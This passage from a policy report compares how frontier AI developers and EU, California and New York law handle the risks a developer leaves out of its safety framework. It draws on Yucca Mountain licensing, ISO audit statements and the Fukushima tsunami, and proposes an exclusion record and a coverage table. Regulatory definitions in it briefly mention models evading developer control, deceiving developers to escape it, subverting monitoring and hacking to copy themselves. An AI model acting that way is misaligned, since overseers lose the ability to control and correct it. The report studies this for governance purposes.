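NRC also told its reviewers to check related classes whenever DOE had excluded one, in case "a narrow definition" had led DOE to exclude it prematurely. For nuclear criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction in the buried waste, reviewers had to confirm that DOE had divided the events only by location (inside a package, near it or far from it). DOE could not divide them further by type of fuel or cause of damage to bring each group below the limit.

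Criticality requires several things to go wrong together, such as water entering a package and the loss of neutron-absorbing material. An analyst who considered each one alone could miss the danger of the combination, so DOE considered them both individually and together before excluding criticality for low probability.

DOE kept three kinds of event in its analysis (earthquakes, volcanic activity and early package failures) and divided all possible futures into eight non-overlapping sets according to which of these occur. One set has none of the events, three have one kind, three have two kinds and one has all three. The probabilities of the eight sets must add up to one, so no combination can drop out unnoticed. DOE later merged the eight sets into four to simplify the calculations, and had to justify doing so.

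### What the written reasons made possible

According to the 2010 draft, NRC staff reviewed the arguments for all 222 exclusions and needed more information or clarification on about 10% of them.

DOE's decision to exclude the effects of earthquakes on groundwater shows how useful such questions can be. An earthquake can squeeze rock and push water upwards, and water that reached the tunnels could speed up the release of waste. DOE first relied on research suggesting a maximum rise of about 50 metres. In later submissions it ran 3,150 scenarios through a model that it considered pessimistic, and 13 produced a rise of more than 175 metres. Some of these were too likely to exclude on the ground of low probability. DOE kept the exclusion on the ground of low consequence. It argued that the model overestimated the rise, and that a rise of 30 to 122 metres, the range of its further estimates,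 would leave the water below the tunnels even in a wetter climate.

Even readers who find this unconvincing can see that the exclusion depends on the size of the model's overestimate, which a specialist could test. Anthropic published no argument for removing nuclear weapons from its policy, so nobody can test that exclusion in the same way.

NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014) concluded that DOE had met the requirements for safety after the repository closed, but the project did not go ahead. DOE had moved to withdraw its application in March 2010, and *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2017), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how both agencies then largely dismantled their capacity to finish licensing. In January 2015, NRC staff recommended against authorising construction because DOE had not met certain other requirements,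 according to Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*. The exclusions have therefore passed an expert review but have not been tested in an operating repository, and testing most of them would take thousands of years.

### The Statement of Applicability

To be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, companies must keep a simpler record called a Statement of Applicability. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems, also requires one.

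Under both standards, an organisation first assesses its risks and chooses controls (measures that reduce those risks, such as restricting access to data). It then compares its choices with a reference list in an annex to the standard, to check that it has not missed any controls it needs. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls and ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38. In the Statement of Applicability, the organisation records which controls it needs and why, and justifies leaving out any control on the list. For example, a company that writes all its own software can exclude the control on supervising outsourced development.

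The statement records which controls a company excluded, not which risks. A developer could account for all 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 without considering whether its model could manipulate people. One of those controls covers assessing the effects of AI systems on society. If a company marks it as applied, a reader learns that the company has a process for such assessments, but not which effects it examined or ignored. Those decisions belong in the risk assessment, and neither standard gives companies a compulsory list of risks to consider.

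Auditors usually start by comparing the statement with the risk assessment to find contradictions, such as a company that excludes supplier controls but keeps all its data with a cloud provider. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether the controls the company claims to use are in place. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate identifies the version of the statement that the auditors checked, so a company cannot replace it with a weaker one and claim the same certification.

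Auditors have a narrower task than NRC staff. They check that the company followed the standard and its own criteria for acceptable risk, but do not decide how much risk the public should bear. The company also chooses which parts of its business to certify, pays the auditor and usually keeps the statement confidential.

The format is still useful because every control on the reference list needs an entry, so a gap is easy to see. If AI developers had to complete a similar list of risks, Amazon and xAI would have had to give a reason, even a poor one, for leaving out manipulation.

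### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

A written record does not protect anyone if nobody has to act on it. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had written evidence of the danger a tsunami posed to its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant years before one struck.

TEPCO obtained permission for the plant in the 1960s on the assumption that a tsunami there would reach 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that hit a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002, it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. That method relied heavily on where large earthquakes had occurred, and the historical record contained no comparable earthquake in the deep trench off Fukushima.

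A few months later, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a different view. It judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a kind that causes large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, with a chance within 30 years of about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular stretch. The two methods differed mainly in how they grouped events. If analysts treat each stretch of the trench separately, a stretch with no recorded earthquake seems safe, but if they treat the whole trench as one class, an earthquake in one part is evidence about the others.

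A 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 per year, roughly 200,000 times the cut-off at Yucca Mountain. The comparison is loose, since a reactor operates for decades and not every such earthquake would flood the plant. But under a rule like Yucca Mountain's, nobody could have excluded this hazard as too unlikely.

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied the government body's scenario to the plant and calculated a wave as high as 15.7 metres. The main buildings of four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Senior managers doubted the scenario and asked the civil engineers' society to study it further, but did not strengthen the plant's defences against such a wave in the meantime. TEPCO reported the calculation to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a wave of about 14 to 15 metres over the site. The water knocked out almost all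 the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO waited because it considered the science unsettled, and Anthropic left out persuasion in 2025 for a similar reason. Asking for more research was reasonable, but TEPCO set no deadline for it and took no interim precautions in proportion to the possible harm. TEPCO also kept the calculation internal for nearly three years, so the regulator could not question the decision as NRC staff questioned DOE's exclusions.

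Secrecy was only part of the problem, since disclosure would have helped only if someone had used it. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded in 2012 that both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and that the regulator had failed to give specific instructions.

Acting on the 2008 figure might not have prevented the accident. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for damages, reasoning that a sea wall based on the calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake and struck from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that the authorities could also have required watertight protection for important equipment. In that judge's view, an imperfect forecast would have been enough, because sealing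 the rooms that held the power supplies would have worked against waves from any direction.

The documents did help investigators and courts establish who knew what and when. That is valuable for accountability and later safety rules, but it came too late to protect the plant.

### How much of this carries over to frontier AI?

Low probability is the ground for exclusion that transfers least well to frontier AI. NRC expected DOE to document volcanic activity within about 50 kilometres of the site over the past 12 million years. For rare events, it wanted comparisons with similar places where many more had occurred. AI developers have only a few years of experience with models whose abilities change from one release to the next. A developer's claim that a risk had a yearly chance of one in 100 million would have almost no evidence behind it. Even long records can mislead. Before Fukushima,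 centuries without an earthquake on one stretch of a trench were little evidence that one would not occur there.

Developers could cite low consequence more often as a reason to exclude a risk, especially where the margin is as wide as it was for erosion. If a small model fails at every step of a task that an attacker would need to complete, developers can tell that it would add little to the risk without knowing the exact probability of an attack. But DOE could judge every item by its effect on one quantity, the radiation dose. AI developers have no common measure for deaths, manipulated elections and unfair job rejections, so they cannot show as easily that omitting a risk would barely change the total.

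Adding up exclusions requires only rough estimates. Suppose a company leaves out 50 independent risks and believes that each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so could be nearly 5% per year. Even if the estimates are poor, the company could use the total to see whether its exclusions might matter as a group, which it cannot learn by justifying each one separately.

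NRC's check against narrow definitions would also be useful for AI. OpenAI defines autonomous replication narrowly and leaves hacking to the cybersecurity category, which avoids counting the same danger twice. But a reviewer following NRC's guidance would ask whether the definition had led to the exclusion, and would check whether the cybersecurity category covers a model that hacks to copy itself. AI has no agreed equivalent of a "common natural process", so developers and reviewers would have to argue about which risks belong together.

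AI also has no agreed list of hazards. DOE could start from an international database specific to waste repositories, whereas the AI taxonomies differ even in what they count as a risk. An AI company could still use a second, independent list, as DOE did, because this does not require such agreement. One team could work from published taxonomies while another started from what the model can do, who can use it and what it is connected to. Any item that only one team found would deserve a closer look.

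A repository's design also changes much more slowly than a frontier model. More than six years passed between DOE's application and the staff's final verdict on safety after closure, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than half that time. A developer may connect a model to new tools, train it further or loosen its safeguards within weeks of release. DOE recorded which exclusions depended on which details of the design, so that engineers who changed a detail could find the exclusions it affected. An AI developer could handle changes to a model the same way, noting, for example, that one exclusion depends on the model being unable to produce video and another on customers being unable to retrain it.

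The biggest difference is that some AI risks come from people who adapt. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may look for the risk that a developer has stopped testing for. An attacker can also try many routes, so excluding each one for its low probability can leave a much larger combined risk. Suppose a developer has excluded 20 routes to a harm because each has only a 1% chance of working. Someone who can try them all has about an 18% chance of success, and more if they learn from each failure.

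The Yucca Mountain rules largely avoid the need to predict human behaviour by specifying it in advance. For human intrusion, DOE had to assume that people looking for groundwater would accidentally drill a single borehole through a waste package, using present-day techniques. It did not have to predict what a determined saboteur might do. Regulators could prescribe similar standard scenarios for AI, which would make developers' results easier to compare, but a developer that prepared only for the prescribed attack would still be exposed to others.

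Adversaries also make it harder to publish reasons. DOE could explain in detail why water would not reach the waste, because the explanation would not make a flood more likely. But a developer that explained in detail why its model cannot help with a biological weapon might reveal which step an attacker needs to find elsewhere. The developer could still publish its decision to exclude the risk and the general reason, and show the sensitive evidence only to reviewers with the expertise and clearance to judge it.

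## What does the law require developers to list and explain?

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on how frontier developers manage severe risks. The laws differ on which known risks a developer must consider, and none clearly requires a developer to publish a reason for every known risk it leaves out.

### How the EU's list is built

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

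The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Measure 2.1 requires companies that sign the code to identify risks in four steps.

A signatory first compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 of the Code gives five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must also draw on a list of examples, which includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, the concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. By contrast, none of the eight company frameworks compared earlier has a separate domain for discrimination or privacy.

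The signatory must also consider incidents, near misses, information about similar models, and research not tied to any one model. The Code suggests gathering that research through literature reviews, incident databases, and interviews with experts or the public. It does not prescribe a taxonomy, so two signatories could read different literature and start with different candidate risks.

The second step is to analyse the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three conditions in the Act's definition and adds six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, such as speed and irreversibility. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of models, and 13 features of a model's configuration or setting, such as its access to tools. It lists manipulation as both a capability and a tendency, which helps signatories avoid treating a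 test of what a model can do as a test of what it tends to do.

The signatory then decides which candidate risks are systemic, and could exclude many of them. Suppose a model discriminates when it screens job applications. Much weaker models do the same, so the signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, even if it harms many applicants. That argument would not satisfy Campos and colleagues' rule, because it doesn't establish that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model.

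Immature science is a weaker excuse for excluding a risk under the Code, because its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Anthropic's footnote on persuasion would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

Finally, the signatory adds the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever its own analysis has found:

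- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs

A signatory cannot drop any of these four risks, even if every expert agrees that its model does not pose that risk. The Code is stricter here than Campos and colleagues. The signatory can still analyse the risk and conclude that it is low, and the Code allows less work for smaller risks. For example, a signatory need not bring in outside evaluators for a risk on which its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

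### What a signatory must write down

Developers must document risk identification across two documents. The company's framework must contain a "high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures" for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This description covers the method but not its results, so a framework could describe the four steps accurately without naming any of the risks the company considered and rejected.

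Measure 7.3 requires more of the Model Report, which a signatory writes for each model or group of related models. The report must include "a description of their systemic risk identification process" for the five types of risk. It must also include "a description of the systemic risks stemming from the model and a justification therefor". Read literally, this requires the signatory to justify the risks it found but not its decisions to leave others out.

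No measure expressly requires a signatory to explain why it dropped a candidate risk, but two provisions come close. The Model Report must include any information relevant to understanding the results of risk identification, and the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could argue that nobody can understand the final list of risks without knowing which ones the signatory rejected. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and to show them to the AI Office on request. Dropping discrimination or the concentration of power is arguably such a decision. A careful signatory would therefore keep its reasons on file, though it could probably wait for the AI Office to ask before sharing them.

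Signatories give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it. They normally submit the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact it only where national security law requires it. For the public, they publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it need not include candidate risks that the signatory rejected.

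The Code is clearer about later changes, requiring a changelog that explains "how and why" the company made each update to its framework. Anthropic's public log for its voluntary policy would not meet that standard because it includes no reasons for dropping risks.

### Providers that have not signed

Companies do not have to sign the Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The Code's stated objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, also state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

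A provider outside the Code must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 of the Act and satisfy the Commission that its own method is adequate. Because the four compulsory risks come from the Code, such a provider could in principle more easily argue that one of them does not belong on its list. In practice, that argument would contradict the Commission, which said that providers of the most advanced models must address all four and added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

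Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. If its framework still covers only the domains that METR found in December 2025, Meta would need to persuade the Commission that nuclear weapons, loss of control and manipulation are not systemic risks of its models, or show that it deals with them elsewhere, and the public might never see its response.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

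California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text, in which a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

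- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law makes three exceptions: risks from information that anyone can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm done in combination with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

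This definition excludes many known risks before a company applies any test of its own. It does not cover hiring discrimination, however many people lose work. It also does not cover a cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every stage, because the cyberattack clause covers only models acting without meaningful oversight. The single-incident condition excludes damage spread across many smaller incidents. If criminals used a model in 200 unrelated attacks that each cost $10 million, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

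In other respects the definition is broader than the companies' own. A cyberattack that caused $40 billion in damage would easily meet California's threshold if the model had acted on its own, but the damage would be too low to count as severe harm under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

The exception for public information also settles part of the argument over which existing tools developers should compare a new model with. California excludes foundation models from the comparison, at least for information. A company whose model can explain how to make a nerve agent could rely on the exception if a textbook already explained it in substantially similar form, but not if only other companies' models did.

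### What a Californian framework must describe

Each large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including industry standards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The ten matters do not include a list of the risks the developer considered or rejected.

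The requirement on thresholds comes closest. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A framework that omits radiological weapons might fail this requirement, since the definition of catastrophic risk names them. But the statute does not explicitly require a separate threshold for each kind of catastrophic risk, and the developer could reply that it had described its approach as required.

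When a developer materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that deleted cyberattack from its framework would probably have to explain why, but one that had never included it would not. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

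A developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

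Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise no more than the law requires. This may partly explain why companies write separate compliance documents. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have taken the lists in theirs largely from the law. Anthropic's corresponds fairly closely to the Californian definition, which names neither manipulation nor automated AI research, and the company's announcement did not mention them either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four domains as the EU's compulsory list and uses California's figures for deaths and damage.

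The split also weakens the duty to give reasons. If a company designates its compliance document as the framework that SB 53 requires, it can arguably remove a risk from its voluntary policy without publishing a justification under the Act. Anthropic's removal of nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy may be an example.

Supporters of this kind of law argue that detailed rules would soon be obsolete. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own practices and letting public bodies check their claims. They treat how detailed a framework should be as an open question.

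The law's provisions for checking compliance are weaker than its disclosure requirements. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that the law lacks a systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This objection is especially strong for exclusions, because a whistleblower can report that a company ignored its own threshold, but if the company never set one, there may be no violation to report.

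### New York's version

An amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the Act copies its framework requirements and the term "catastrophic risk" from SB 53. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, three kinds of conduct and exceptions as SB 53, so it includes and excludes the same risks.

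New York's law differs in requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten matters. A regulator could use those words to reject a framework that mentions thresholds without explaining them, but they do not add rejected risks to the list of matters. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law also gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be the most likely body to require developers to explain exclusions, if its powers extend that far.

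The table compares the regimes.

| | EU, signatory of the Code | EU, non-signatory | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the list? | The Code fixes four risks; the provider identifies others from five types | The provider, subject to the Commission's judgement | The statute limits the scope; the developer sets thresholds within it | As in California |
| May a developer omit a known risk? | Not the four; others if it judges them not systemic | Only if it can defend the omission to the Commission | Yes, if the risk is outside the definition; otherwise unclear | As in California |
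| Must it give reasons? | For the risks it identifies; for rejected ones, arguably on request | When the Commission requires them as evidence of compliance | Only when it materially changes its framework | As in California |
| Who can read them? | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The Commission | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions |

### Harmful manipulation under each law

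The EU's Code directly covers the risk that a political group uses a frontier model to mislead ten million voters about an election through long, personalised conversations. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and it mentions multi-turn conversations and harm to democratic processes.

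A signatory must write scenarios for the risk of manipulation, evaluate its model for that risk and define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code does not allow this for the four specified risks, so a signatory must define tiers for manipulation even though persuasion is difficult to measure. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, describes no tiers for manipulation in its published *Frontier Governance Framework*. That appears to fall short of the Code's wording, unless the version OpenAI gave the AI Office contains more.

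Amazon and xAI left manipulation out of their frameworks without giving a reason. Both have signed the safety chapter, which commits them to identifying this risk for every model the chapter covers. They may be doing so in reports that only the AI Office can read.

The Code is less clear about other forms of manipulation. A lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot does not fit the definition well, since nobody is strategically targeting a large population. A signatory could still list it as a candidate risk to public mental health, one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. The signatory would then have to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and could drop it if simpler chatbots have the same effect.

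Under California law, the election campaign would not count as a catastrophic risk even if it changed the result. It involves no weapon or cyberattack, the group is directing the model, and misleading voters is not one of the four crimes in the definition. If the messages set off a riot that killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough, but the model's conduct would probably still not qualify.

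Two narrower kinds of manipulation come under the Californian law. The first is theft by false pretence, which could cover a model that acted on its own and tricked people out of more than $1 billion in one incident. The second is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, which would meet the third condition if the consequences were grave enough. Developers must also report certain deceptive attempts to subvert their monitoring, even before anyone is hurt. New York's definition leads to the same results.

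A company could therefore have to assess election manipulation for the AI Office but lawfully omit it from its California and New York frameworks. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, is a likely example.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by then, and that xAI, which Soares calls X, had signed only the safety and security chapter.

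The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Such requests are a preliminary step, but the AI Office could use the same power to ask a provider why a risk is missing from its list. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers.

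The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, did not relax these duties. It postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also introduced a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. A provider may still decide that such content is not a systemic risk of its model, but the ban applies anyway.

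SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to add any new kind of danger on its own initiative. A bill in the New York State Senate would require regulations by July 2028 that set minimum standards for frameworks, but only to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk.

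Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the state is the first to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, so they would catch a broken commitment but not necessarily a risk that the framework leaves out.

Federal law could still override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already pre-empts some of them. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law at the start of December,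 according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state probably could not have introduced a requirement that developers explain why they excluded a risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, instead proposed a federal minimum that would allow more protective state laws. States might then be able to require such explanations, but the full text of the new version has not been released.

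## What should the record of an exclusion contain?

None of these laws specifies how a developer should explain an exclusion, so a developer that wants to explain one has to design its own record. No other published guidance covers the whole task, but guidance on risk registers, safety cases and intelligence analysis together covers most of it.

### Guidance a developer can borrow

The nearest precedent in AI is a single instruction in *Measure*, a chapter of NIST's playbook for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST advises organisations to document the risks they have identified but will not measure, and to justify the decision. It does not explain what would count as a good justification, and it is now revising the framework.

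British military projects keep a hazard log, a running record of possible dangers and what the team has done about them. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* guidance, teams should close a hazard's entry instead of deleting it, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and add a justification. If Anthropic had followed this practice in 2026, nuclear weapons would still appear in its policy as a closed entry with a reason.

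Campos and colleagues suggest that AI developers keep a similar register. For each risk, it would list an owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the indicators the developer tracks, and an action plan. Most of these fields would be blank for an excluded risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the scope and assumptions under which the developer identified the risk, the method it used, and a history of changes. These fields work for both managed and excluded risks.

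The reasoning in the record can follow that of a safety case, in which a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to state the conditions under which the argument holds. An exclusion is like a very small safety case whose only claim is that nobody needs to assess this risk for this model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds "defeaters", which are recorded sources of doubt about part of a claim.

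US intelligence analysts also have to judge, from incomplete evidence, what adversaries might do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires them to acknowledge significant contrary information and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgement.

The table combines these sources into ten fields. Only NIST, Campos and colleagues, and the Ministry of Defence discuss excluding risks, so applying the other guidance to exclusions is an inference.

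| Field | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and its published source | To see exactly what the developer left out | Partly published: Campos and colleagues start from the literature but do not ask for a link to each entry |
| Model, deployment and period | Because an exclusion may be right for one model and wrong for the next | Published: Buhl and colleagues; UK Ministry of Defence |
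| Type of reason | Because different reasons need different evidence | Partly published: UK Ministry of Defence has two labels |
| Evidence, with citations | To check the reason | Published: Campos and colleagues and NIST require a justification |
| Contrary evidence and dissent | To see what the developer knew and overruled | Published for other purposes: ODNI |
| Confidence | To tell a firm finding from a guess | Published for other purposes: ODNI |
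| Who decided and who reviewed | To know who is answerable and whether the reviewer was independent | Partly published: Campos and colleagues; NIST |
| Where the developer handles the risk instead | To check that somebody is doing the work | Inference |
| Reopening condition and review date | To know when the exclusion stops being valid | Published for other purposes: ODNI; Buhl and colleagues |
| Changes since the last version | To notice exclusions that the developer has added or reworded | Published: Ziosi and colleagues |

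The record should include a field for where the developer handles the excluded risk, because developers sometimes move a risk to other teams, as OpenAI did with persuasion. This field should list the team, the work it does and where it publishes results.

A developer should label its reason for excluding a risk as one of three types: the risk cannot apply to this model, it is negligible, or the taxonomy entry does not describe a harm (as with "subverting state power"). A developer whose reason fits none of these probably has grounds to postpone a threshold or move the work, but not to exclude the risk. As evidence, Stelling and colleagues accept academic literature or scientific consensus, threat modelling that the company explains openly, or validation by named outside experts who give reasons.

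Confidence needs its own field because it differs from likelihood. A developer might think a catastrophe very unlikely but have little confidence in that estimate. To avoid confusion, ODNI tells analysts not to state both in the same sentence. But ODNI's terms for likelihood are too coarse for recording exclusions. The lowest band, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe would be a strong reason to assess a risk. Developers need numbers or more precise terms for small probabilities.

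Campos and colleagues want the managers who make risk decisions to be separate from the people who advise on them, and NIST wants assessors who did not build the system. For exclusions, the reviewer should also not belong to the team that would have to do the testing if the risk stayed on the list, since that team benefits from leaving it out.

### Reopening conditions

A reopening condition is a stated event or finding that requires the developer to reconsider an exclusion. To be usable, it must specify an event that outsiders can observe and how soon the developer must respond. "We will revisit this as the science develops" does not work as a reopening condition because nobody can tell when it has been met.

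In an example Buhl and colleagues give from a sketch of a safety case, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training using up to 10% of the computing used in the original training run. Once the model has passed these limits, the developer must prepare a new case. Outsiders can tell that a year has passed, but they can't tell how much computing the developer has used unless it publishes the figure. A condition that outsiders can't check therefore needs a promise of disclosure.

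Each assumption behind an exclusion needs its own condition, because assumptions can fail separately. A review date covers events nobody foresaw. The record should also state what happens if the developer does nothing. The safest default is for the exclusion to lapse and the risk to return to the list until somebody makes a new decision. TEPCO had no such default when it asked for more research on tsunamis, and the question stayed open for nearly three years.

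### The coverage table

Individual records only explain the exclusions that a developer knows it has made. To find the others, it can take a published taxonomy, list every entry in a coverage table, and give each one of four marks:

- Assessed: the developer examines the risk, and the table says where it reports the results.
- Merged: the developer treats the entry as part of another item, which the table names.
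- Handled elsewhere: a named team does named work on the risk outside the safety framework.
- Excluded: the developer does not assess the risk, and the table links to a record.

No published AI guidance requires such a table. It adapts the Statement of Applicability from information security, listing risks instead of controls. The extract below uses entries from the AI Risk Repository for a hypothetical model that takes in and produces only text.

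| Repository entry | Part of the entry | Mark | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Cyberattack | Assessed | System card, cyber results |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Nuclear weapons: help to states | Assessed | Summary of classified tests |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Nuclear weapons: help to other groups | Excluded | Nuclear record |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Scam messages | Assessed | System card, fraud results |
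| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Forged video | Excluded | Video record |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Swaying public opinion | Excluded | Manipulation record |
| Dangerous capabilities | Persuasion | Merged | Swaying public opinion |
| Overreliance | Dependence on a chatbot | Handled elsewhere | User wellbeing team, September 2026 study |

The developer split the broad entries because a single "assessed" mark for cyberattacks and weapons would have hidden the nuclear exclusion. The persuasion row shows why the record must name the entry that a risk was merged into. The developer merged persuasion into public opinion and then excluded public opinion, so it excluded both.

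Outsiders can check that the table is complete by adding up its entries. Suppose a company works through the 314 categories at the most detailed level of AIR 2024. If it marks 120 as assessed, 130 as merged, 30 as handled elsewhere and 33 as excluded, the total is 313, so one category is missing.

A complete table can still mislead. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier researchers that taxonomies may give a false sense of completeness. A reader can use the table to spot unaddressed risks only if they are in the chosen taxonomy, so the developer should name the taxonomy's version and add rows for known risks from other sources.

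### An easy exclusion: synthetic video

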